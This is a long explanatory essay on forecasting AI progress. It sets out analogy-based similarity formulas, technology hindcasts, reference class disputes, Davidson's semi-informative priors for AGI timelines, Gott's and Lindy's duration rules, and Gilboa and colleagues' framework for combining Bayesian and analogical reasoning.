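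The formula follows from two main assumptions, that the order of the cases does not matter and that combining two sets of cases gives a probability between those the sets give separately. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) illustrates the second assumption with two doctors who reason alike but have treated different patients. If each doctor thinks an operation is more likely to succeed than fail, pooling their records should not reverse that conclusion. Billot and colleagues proved that, with a few technical conditions, these assumptions lead to the formula when there are at least three possible outcomes. The same group derived the yes-or-no version separately. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Wang, 2019), a comment on the original paper, extended the proof to sets in which several cases imply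 the same probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that AI time horizons will keep growing at their present pace for some years. The forecaster compares AI with computer chips and solar power, which kept growing, and with the airspeed record, which levelled off. A second forecaster uses the same three cases but thinks AI is more like aircraft than like chips. The similarity judgments in this example are invented.

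| Past technology | Outcome | Forecaster's similarity | Rival's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | kept growing | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Solar power | kept growing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Airspeed record | levelled off | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Probability of continued growth** | | **80%** | **50%** |

The forecaster's 80% is (0.5 + 0.3) / 1, and the rival's 50% is (0.2 + 0.3) / 1. They agree about every historical fact, so they disagree only about similarity. Billot and colleagues' proof does not resolve this disagreement, because it shows how to use similarities but not how to choose them.

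The result also depends on what counts as one case. The airspeed record could be three cases, since propeller planes, turbojets and ramjets each reached a limit. If each has a similarity of 0.2, the forecaster's 80% falls to 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%, without any new information. Gilboa and colleagues raise the same problem with wars, since a historian can split a long conflict into several wars or merge several into one.

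Two other limits of the formula matter for AI. It gives zero probability to any outcome that never occurred in the past cases, and if there is only one past case, it gives that case's outcome a probability of 1. Billot and colleagues therefore recommend it only for large sets of cases. Statisticians can make these probabilities less extreme by adding a few imaginary cases, as Laplace's rule does.

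Gilboa and colleagues also point out that the formula cannot extrapolate a trend. If an event happened 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time as some variable rose from 1 to 4, most people would guess 50% when the variable reaches 5, but the formula cannot give more than 40%. Similarly, the average of past technologies' doubling times cannot be shorter than the shortest of them, even if AI is already improving faster.

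Finally, the cases should not affect one another. In the example they do, because cheaper chips are one reason AI has improved. An end to chip progress would add another case of a technology levelling off, but it would also remove one of the causes of AI progress.

### Tests on past technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is the best test of forecasting from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors and beer, and kept the 53 that had improved significantly. They then made 6,391 hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data available by then. They made each one by extending the average yearly change over the previous five years, up to 20 years ahead.

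In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, m the number of past changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. The factor in front accounts for uncertainty about the size of the shocks. With five years of data, the typical error is 1.5 times K after one year and 7.7 times K after ten. For a technology whose cost typically strays about 10% from its trend each year, the ten-year forecast would be off by a factor of about 2.2. With 30 years of data, that factor falls to about 1.5.

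The hindcasts fitted this pattern well once Farmer and Lafond accounted for changes in successive years often being similar. The rescaled errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution, so Farmer and Lafond could pool these errors to forecast a single technology. For example, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

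This method usefully combines a trend with a reference class. The technology's own record supplies the growth rate, and the other technologies show how wrong such extrapolations tend to be. These errors include ones caused by sudden changes of trend, which Farmer and Lafond found were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. A forecaster can therefore allow for the chance of another such change without knowing what caused the earlier ones.

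The reference class favors steady progress, however, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which ones had improved. They left out 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out.

AI's rate of improvement is also outside the range of the reference class. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, and the fastest, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, nearly three times the rate of DNA sequencing on a logarithmic scale. The hindcasts also measured costs rather than capabilities. Their error formula is a reasonable starting point for AI, but its intervals are probably too narrow.

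A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared two ways of extending a cost trend. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls steadily with time, while in Wright's law it falls with the total amount produced. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence for a forecast than it seems.

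Average errors could hide rare but enormous jumps. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the trends.

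Grace treats 32% as an upper bound on the chance that a new technology will make a sudden jump, because of how the cases were chosen. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* explains that people had suggested many of the cases because they looked discontinuous, and the researchers then kept the strongest candidates. A forecaster could instead use the study's average annual rate of 0.1% per trend, which would give about a 1% chance in a decade.

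Neither figure applies easily to time horizons. At 3.6 months per doubling, a century of progress is more than 300 doublings, and no plausible measurement would show a jump that large. Grace's finding about growth rates is more useful. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore be a sign that faster growth will follow. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a reason not to dismiss a surprisingly high measurement as a one-time event.

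The study also shows that a past case may not have one definite outcome. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warships of the period followed a superexponential curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The forecaster has to choose a growth model to decide how far ahead of its time the ship was, and analogies were supposed to avoid that choice. The superexponential curve did not last, since nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years after the *Great Eastern*.

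### What the common analogies imply for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. If AI is similar, its economic effects will come long after the capabilities that make them possible. This analogy is about how quickly people adopt a technology, so it has little bearing on how quickly the time horizon will grow.

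The airspeed record is more relevant to capability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, propeller planes improved until they reached their limit, then turbojets replaced them and reached theirs, and then ramjets took over. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster, and the record has stood since. By this analogy, AI will keep improving as long as researchers find new methods and someone pays for them, then level off. The analogy does not show which method will be the last.

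Solar power supports the opposite expectation. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* predicted that the growth of solar installations would soon level off, but it did not. Astral Codex Ten also cites the United Nations' repeated predictions that falling birth rates would flatten out, and the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data shortly before new systems exceeded it. These examples show that people often expect trends to level off sooner than they do. But the blog chose them because the forecasts failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts are right. The blog favors understanding what drives a trend, and relying on how long it has lasted only when nobody understands the cause.

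The economist Robin Hanson uses the longest history. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry, so the doubling time shrank by a factor of 250 at the first transition and about 67 at the second. If a transition to an AI economy shrank it by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. No other analogy here implies such fast growth, but the forecast is based on only two transitions. It also concerns total output, which could grow at a very different rate from the time horizon.

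These cases suggest different forecasts partly because they bear on different questions. Even people who agree on the question can disagree about which reference class to use, because AI is a computer technology, a general-purpose technology, a recipient of huge investment, and perhaps the start of a new kind of economy. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only frequentism. In Gilboa and colleagues' example, a doctor estimating the chance that an operation will succeed can use the success rate for all patients, patients of the same age, or patients of the same surgeon, and get a different number each time.

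For a patient, some of these choices are clearly better than others, and the doctor usually has no reason to prefer a particular answer. AI forecasters often do prefer one, and they know how each past technology turned out. A forecaster who expects AI to level off can choose airspeed as the analogy, one who doesn't can choose solar power, and both can say that their forecast comes from history.

### The dispute over "outside view"

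This freedom of choice is behind a long-running dispute over the term "outside view", which began with *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), a post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He had heard people apply the term to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and even the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. People had called one well-known forecasting model both an outside view and an inside view.

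Kokotajlo mainly objects that these methods gain credibility by association with reference class forecasting, which has good evidence behind it. By Kokotajlo's estimate, only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class at all. The post recommends dropping both terms and naming the actual method. Kokotajlo also argues that the outside view would work much better for AI takeoffs (rapid rises to far greater capability) if there had been many of them, so it is backwards to say forecasters must take the outside view because nobody has ever seen one.

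The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that new terms would help, because people could choose cases that gave the answer they wanted and call the result reference class forecasting. He proposed treating an argument as only an analogy if the new case differs from the cases in the class more than they differ from one another. Experiments that favored the outside view used much closer matches, such as predicting when people will buy their Christmas presents from when they bought them in earlier years.

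A new British road probably passes this test, since it is no more unusual than many of the 172 in its class. The time horizon fails when compared with Farmer and Lafond's technologies, because its growth rate is far above the highest of theirs. By this standard, every historical comparison in the previous section is an analogy. Those comparisons still have some value, but forecasters who use them cannot claim the accuracy that experiments found for reference classes.

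Others defended the term. One commenter replied that even assuming next year will resemble the last ten years is a judgment about similarity, so close and distant classes differ only in degree. Another noted that the forecasters in Philip Tetlock's tournaments, who mostly predicted political events, also had many reference classes to choose from and still forecast well, so people can often choose a class sensibly. But political events have many more close precedents than AI does.

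The same commenter gave an example of a reference class that AI forecasters had neglected. Some people argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match a human brain. But Hans Moravec, Nick Bostrom and Rodney Brooks had made similar claims about much older machines. An expert's judgment that a machine matches an insect is weak evidence if experts have said the same about very different machines. People disagreed about which of the three cases belonged in the class, as a reply objected that Bostrom's remark was probably a joke, and the commenter agreed that Brooks had claimed only some features of insect intelligence.

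A later reviewer of the post argued that a complete ban goes too far and that people should just ask each other what they mean. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by the ban. Another reviewer still finds the terms useful, because outside views rely on patterns in past cases and inside views rely on causes. But that reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's sequence of economies an "outside view" had made it sound stronger than it is. Whether forecasters list their cases matters more than which terms they use, because a list lets others see which cases are missing.

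### Limiting the choice of class

One proposed solution is to use several classes and report all the results. If computer technologies, transport technologies and general-purpose technologies all imply about a 70% chance of continued growth, the choice of class hardly matters. If the results range from 50% to 80%, the forecaster should report the range. Averaging gives a single number, but it depends on which classes are included, so a forecaster can still shift it by adding a favorable one.

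Using more cases does not guarantee a better forecast either. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the experts' analogies. One was to choose the outcome with the highest total similarity, much as the similarity formula would. These methods were right 39% or 40% of the time, while using each expert's closest analogy was right 46% of the time. The difference is small for a study of eight conflicts, but it is a reason not to assume that distant analogies add useful information.

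Forecasters can also fix the reference class and the similarities in advance. In 2004, the company planning Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 expected it to cost about £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies and optimism. The consultants Ove Arup, who reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, added the Department for Transport's standard 57% for rail to the base cost of £255 million. This gave a budget of £400 million, which the project would have an 80% chance of staying within. The company could not pick a more favorable class, because the department had already decided which projects belonged with rail.

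AI forecasters could do something similar by publishing their cases and similarities before METR's next measurement. This would prevent them from dropping airspeed from the list in response to a high result, but they would still have made the list knowing that airspeed had levelled off. A better safeguard than choosing famous examples would be to include every technology in an existing database, as the department did with completed roads. Forecasters could also ask people to rate similarity from a description that leaves out the outcome, although most people would still recognize solar power.

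The most ambitious cure is to learn the similarities from data. Gilboa and colleagues describe each case by a set of measurable features and define similarity as

s(x, x′) = exp(−√(Σⱼ wⱼ · (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²))

Here xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the values of feature j in two cases, and the weight wⱼ is the importance of that feature. For technologies, the features might include the growth in spending and the distance from a known physical limit. For each possible set of weights, the method predicts every past case from the others and adds up the squared errors. It then keeps the weights with the smallest total error.

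Learning the weights lets forecasters test which similarities predict well instead of arguing about which cases seem similar. However, Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the assumption about combining sets of cases that they used to justify the formula. They suggest keeping the weights fixed between periodic updates.

A greater problem for AI is the small number of cases. When the method predicts airspeed from chips and solar power, it wrongly forecasts continued growth whatever the weights, because those two kept growing. Its predictions for chips and solar power improve as airspeed becomes less similar to both, so it will give enormous weight to any feature that separates aircraft from the other two, such as whether the technology is made of silicon. AI runs on silicon chips, so the forecast for continued growth would be close to 100%.

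Such an accident would be less likely with dozens of technologies. Farmer and Lafond's records could provide them, and a forecaster could use hindcasts to check whether learned weights beat equal ones. But those records cover costs, and the features that predict whether a cost will keep falling may not predict whether an AI's capability will keep rising.

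## Estimating from how long a trend or a search has already lasted

Learning similarities from data takes dozens of past cases, but some forecasting rules need little more than how long a search or trend has already lasted. Forecasters use them to estimate when a search such as the attempt to build AI as capable as people will succeed, or when a trend such as the exponential growth of METR's time horizon will end. The mathematics is the same because both are estimates of the time until an event that has not happened yet.

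### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early 19th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to a search, Laplace's method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability p of success, and starts with every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each value of p by that amount. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under the new credences:

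∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Dividing successes by trials would give a chance of zero if every trial so far has failed, even if there has been only one. Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before dividing.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

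Davidson considers this far too high. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

### The semi-informative prior

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability f, which Laplace's rule fixes at 1/2. A second input, the number of virtual successes v, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. The prior is equivalent to having already seen v successes and w failures, with f = v/(v + w). After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is v/(v + w + n), which rearranges to

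P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

With one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(1/f + n), where f is the chance of success on the first trial. The chance of success within the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1). Davidson's central value for f is 1/300. After 70 failed years, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of success is 1/370, or 0.27%, in the next year and 10/379, or about 2.6%, in the next ten years.

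| First-trial probability | Next year, after 70 failures | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

When f is 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Someone who thinks the search will probably take centuries would not be surprised by a few decades of failure. Davidson therefore argues that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away, and that anyone who now gives it a very low chance must have thought it extremely hard from the start.

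The number of virtual successes matters less. Davidson chose it by asking which updates seem reasonable. If the annual chance of success starts at 1/100, a century of failure lowers it to 1/1100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/110 with ten. The first change seems too large and the last too small, so Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

The first-trial probability comes from reference classes, and Davidson used four.

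| Reference class | Evidence | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, with less than half a success expected per decade | below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | below 1/130 |
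| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians had solved about 1 in 170 open ones per year | about 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, but its 11 examples are all successes, which biases the estimate upwards. The value of 1/300 is deliberately cautious and equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person's estimates could differ from these by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains the method, lists the choice of classes among the parts that most affect the result.

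Setting f this way solves the problem with units. A forecaster who wants a 25% chance of success within a century can choose either a yearly or a monthly f that gives that chance, and the forecasts will be almost identical.

### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. The justification is a standard economic model of research,

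dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ reflects whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is below 1, the solution is A = k · R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is total researcher-years and k is a constant. Each 1% increase in R then raises A by the same percentage. If each of those increases in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% increase in R.

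Under this definition, faster growth in research means more trials per year. Davidson took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field, based on US research from 1930 to 2014, and estimated 11% for AI from the number of published papers. A year of AI research then contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. If f is 1/300 for a typical year, the 70 years to 2026 count as about 174 failures, and the next ten years will add about 25 trials if growth continues. The ten-year chance is 25/498, or 5%, compared with 2.6% when counting years. The chance only doubles, despite 2.5 times as many trials, because the faster growth also increases the number of past failures.

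Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power (compute) used for the largest training run. To set f, Davidson treated one doubling of total research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The ratio came from an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 44-fold while total research roughly doubled.

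On Davidson's assumptions, the compute used in the largest training run grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020. It would grow by another three by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million, or by six if it cost $100 billion. With f at 1/300 per typical year, these two cases give a 7% and a 13% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's central compute-based estimate is 15%, partly because it includes versions that start counting failures much later than 1956.

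Davidson published these probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036:

| Trials counted in | Low f | Central f | High f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

To combine them, Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30%, gave the last 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then updated the weights to reflect the failure to build AGI by 2020. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. These estimates date from March 2021. In a later review of timeline models, Epoch AI staff rated this one the best of those based on the outside view, but they trusted it less than Cotra's model of the compute needed to match biological brains. Cotra's model gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while Davidson's gave 11%.

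### Gott's argument and Lindy's law

The best-known rule for trends comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in the solar system, and Gott likewise assumes that the present is not a special time in the life of whatever one is observing.

Suppose a trend has lasted t years and will last T years in all. If now is a random moment in its life, the fraction t/T that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least x more years if T is at least t + x, which is the same as t/T being at most t/(t + x). Therefore

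P(at least x more years) = t / (t + x)

The median remaining life is t, because the formula gives 1/2 when x equals t. The remaining life has a 95% chance of being between t/39 and 39t. The mean is infinite, because the chance that the remaining life exceeds x falls too slowly as x grows.

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests, including one on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day the first paper appeared. By 2003, 312 of these cases were decided, assuming nobody stays in office past the age of 100. The 95% interval was right for 295 of the 312, or 94.6%.

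The same idea is popularly known as Lindy's law. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot proposed it in 1982, and the writer Nassim Taleb gave the example of a book that has been in print for 40 years and can expect another 40. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that "expect" could refer to the median or the mean remaining life, which cannot both always equal the age. If the median does, the chance of lasting x more years follows Gott's formula. If the mean does, the chance is (t/(t + x))², which is much lower for large x.

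Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the median version to AI. If the current trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%. The mean version gives 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Using half a virtual success, which Davidson finds plausible, gives 1 − √(7/9), or 12%.

The choice of starting date matters as much, because METR's trend sped up in 2024 and the pace of Anthropic's systems roughly doubled in late 2025.

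| Trend dated from | Approximate age | Ends within two years | Ends within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 | 3 years | 40% | 63% |
| Late 2025 | 1 year | 67% | 83% |

The 22% covers speed-ups as well as slowdowns, because either one ends a trend. The 2024 speed-up, for example, ended an earlier trend. The formula does not predict the direction or size of the next change.

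The rule also doesn't supply a growth rate, so the forecaster has to take one from the same period as the trend's age. At METR's doubling time of 196 days since 2019, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 530 hours in two years. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, it would grow to about 4,000 hours. Someone who expects 4,000 hours and gives the trend a 78% chance of lasting those two years has combined the recent trend's growth rate with the older trend's age. The recent trend is only about three years old, so its chance of lasting two more years under this rule is 60%.

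### What the rules take from Bayes and what from analogy

Gott's formula also follows from Bayes' rule, without any random moment. Ord assumes that a trend has a constant chance k of ending per year, called its hazard rate, but that nobody knows k. If k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum K, the chance of surviving to age t is the average of e^(−kt) over those values:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt)

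The approximation holds once Kt is large. Dividing S(t + x) by S(t) then gives t/(t + x), which is Gott's formula. Trends with high hazard rates usually end early, so each year a trend survives is evidence that its rate is low. The forecaster's estimate of the rate therefore falls over time, even if the trend itself becomes no more robust.

Davidson's rule has nearly the same form. With one virtual success, the chance that a search fails for another x years is

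(n + 1/f − 1) / (n + 1/f − 1 + x)

This is Gott's formula with 1/f − 1 years added to the age, where f is the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore has the same effect as 299 extra years of failure. After 70 real years, the search has an effective age of 369 years, so the median wait is another 369 years. Laplace's rule adds only one year, which is why it forecasts much shorter waits.

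The 299 years come from analogy, because Davidson chose f by comparing AGI with other technologies and with mathematical conjectures. Gott's formula makes a similar comparison implicitly. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that, once the age is known, the formula is right only if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T². A forecaster who applies the formula to AI therefore assumes that AI trends come from a population with that distribution, in which short durations are common and very long ones are rare. Bayes' rule determines how the estimate changes with each year the trend or search continues, but the starting point is a judgment about what AI resembles, so it is fully subject to the reference class problem.

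### Choosing the start date

Davidson tested how much the start date changes the estimated probability of AGI by 2036. Under Laplace's rule, counting from 1800 gives 7% and counting from 2000 gives 43%. With f at 1/300, the range is only 2.3% to 4.8%, for starts in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, and in 2000. A start in 5000 BC, which could be defended on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, would lower the figure to 0.22%. Because ancient societies made very little technological progress per year, Davidson also weighted years by progress. All the centuries before 1956 then counted as only about 140 trials, and the estimate was 3.1%.

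Lindy's law has no such protection, because the trend's age is its only input. People also choose a trend's starting date after seeing the data. Nobody would have dated a new trend from early 2024 until enough later measurements had shown a change of slope, and one analyst may treat a small change as the start of a new trend while another treats it as noise. An analyst can therefore get a longer forecast by ignoring the change, or a shorter one by dating the trend from it.

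### Whether now is a random moment

Caves's main objection to Gott's argument is that, although half of all phenomena now in progress are in the first half of their lives, it does not follow that a particular phenomenon of known age has a 50% chance of lasting that long again. Once forecasters know the age, they should take the prior over total durations, remove durations shorter than that age, and rescale the rest.

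Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of a physics department. Six were over ten years old. For each of these six, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, with odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favor. Gott's formula gives each dog a 50% chance of reaching that age, which would make Gott's expected winnings $3,000. Gott declined, and by mid-2008 all six dogs had died before reaching the required age. Gott replies that the formula applies to a random dog or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition.

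This reply makes the formula hard to use for AI, because people did not pick the time-horizon trend at random. They ask how long it will last because it has been unusually fast and has attracted attention. Gott would not apply the formula at a wedding, since guests are there because the marriage is beginning. A forecaster who starts watching a trend when it becomes famous is in a similar position.

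A reader raised a related problem in a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post of Davidson's introduction. If the number of people interested in AI timelines grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival. A random member of that group should therefore expect AGI much sooner than someone at a random point in time would.

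The tests on world leaders do not remove these doubts. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), an earlier paper by Caves, argues that the 95% intervals are so wide that success is easy. For the musical *Cats*, which had run for 3,885 days, the interval went from 100 days to 415 years. A harder test is whether very long lives are as common as the formula implies. For example, the formula gave Gott, at age 46, a one in three chance of living past 139.

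Ord's derivation doesn't assume that we observe a trend at a random moment, but it does require that hazard rates very close to zero be possible. A forecaster might instead be sure that every AI trend has at least a 10% chance per year of changing, because new training methods arrive so often. If all rates above that floor are equally likely, the chance that a seven-year trend survives two more years is e^(−0.2) · 7/9, or 64%. The chance that it ends within those two years is then 36%, compared with 22% without the floor. However long the trend lasts, the estimated yearly hazard can never fall below the floor.

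### Knowledge the rules leave out

Gott's example of Bill Clinton's presidency shows how much a forecaster can gain by using more than the elapsed time. Clinton had been US president for 127 days on the day the first paper appeared.

| Evidence used | 95% interval for the remaining time in office |
|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 days |
| Earlier presidents' time in office | 72 to 4,295 days |
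| Earlier presidents and constitutional rules | 226 to 2,796 days |

Clinton left office 2,795 days later. All three intervals were correct, but only the last was based on any knowledge of how the presidency works. Caves accepts Gott's rule when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scales, but AI has several, such as how long it takes to build a data center or train a new system.

For AGI, leaving out this knowledge can push the forecast the wrong way. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. The calculation would be the same whether AI had stagnated or improved enormously, because the rule uses only the fact that the search had not yet succeeded. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, and says the method is not useful when people can measure progress toward the goal and extrapolate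 it. By that standard, the method is a poor way to forecast when the time horizon will reach a month, since METR publishes measurements of the time horizon.

Alexander defends Lindy's law as a default for people who reject explanations of what drives a trend. Some critics dismiss detailed models of AI progress as guesswork, then predict that the trend is about to level off. He replies that they should either offer their own model, with estimates of things like data center growth and algorithmic progress, or treat AI as a black box and accept what Lindy's law implies.

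This is a fair reply to someone who claims to know nothing about AI progress but is confident of an imminent plateau. It gives less support to confidence that progress will continue for long, since the same rule gives a seven-year trend only a 41% chance of lasting another ten years, and a three-year trend a 23% chance. It also has little force against a critic who knows one relevant fact, such as a limit on electricity supply, because that critic can put the fact into the prior instead of treating AI as a black box.

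## How weight should move between growth models and analogies

Rules based on elapsed time already combine Bayes' rule with analogies, but a forecaster with a set of growth models and a list of past cases must also decide how much to trust each, and when a new measurement should change that. *Dynamics of inductive inference in a unified framework* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) treats Bayesian and analogy-based reasoning as special cases of one way of learning.

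### Conjectures and their weights

In their theory, a conjecture is any claim that rules out some possible course of events. Their example is a forecaster who predicts each year whether the price of oil will rise. One kind of conjecture is a complete history, which specifies the price, the demand for oil and the level of conflict in the Middle East for every year. Another is a rule, such as "if conflict rises, so does the price". An analogy is a conjecture that two particular years will have the same outcome.

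The forecaster gives each conjecture a weight and discards it once an observation contradicts it. The survivors then determine the prediction:

support for outcome y = Σ φ(A), summed over the surviving conjectures A that predict y

Here φ(A) is the weight of conjecture A, and the outcome with the most support is the most likely. Conjectures that imply nothing about the coming year do not count, so the rule about conflict has no effect in a year when conflict does not rise. In a working paper with the same title, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2011) compare conjectures to experts who must leave the room after one wrong forecast.

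A Bayesian puts all the weight on complete histories. Discarding the refuted histories and rescaling the rest is then the same as applying Bayes' rule. A growth model with measurement error spreads weight over many histories, with most of it on those close to the curve. If all the weight is on analogies, the sum ranks outcomes in the same order as the similarity formula.

### A forecaster who does not know the process

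Suppose a forecaster has to predict, for each of 20 quarters, whether the longest time horizon will keep up with its trend. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of yes and no. The forecaster has no idea which is right, so she spreads a weight of 0.9 evenly over them and the other 0.1 evenly over the 190 analogies between pairs of quarters.

Each observation rules out half of the remaining sequences. After ten observations, 1,024 sequences survive, with a total weight of 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009. Ten analogies apply to quarter 11, one for each earlier quarter, and their total weight is 10 × 0.1/190, or about 0.0053.

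| Quarters observed | Weight of surviving sequences | Weight of analogies for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0053 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 0.0079 |

The analogies begin to outweigh the sequences after eight observations. Suppose seven of the first ten answers were yes. The sequences that match those answers still support yes and no equally for quarter 11, because an even spread over sequences gives each quarter a 50% chance of yes regardless of earlier answers. The analogies favor yes by 7 to 3. Adding the support from both and converting the total to a probability gives a 67% chance of yes.

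Gilboa and colleagues prove that this happens in general, under three assumptions. First, the forecaster gives some weight to complete histories and some to analogies. Second, no history of length t gets more than P(t) times the weight of another of the same length, where P is a polynomial such as t². They call this assumption ignorance, and an even spread is its extreme case. Third, the weights of the analogies are not too unequal, although recent cases may count for much more than old ones. The weight of the surviving histories divided by the weight of the relevant analogies then goes to zero, whatever happens.

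The proof compares how fast two kinds of weight shrink. If each period has d possible observations, there are at least dᵗ histories of length t, so the ignorance assumption limits each history's weight to P(t)/dᵗ, which shrinks exponentially. The number of analogies grows only polynomially, so their weight shrinks much more slowly. Gilboa's summary in *A Unified Model of Inductive Reasoning* is that Bayesian reasoning disappears in the limit for someone who tries to be open-minded about an unknown process.

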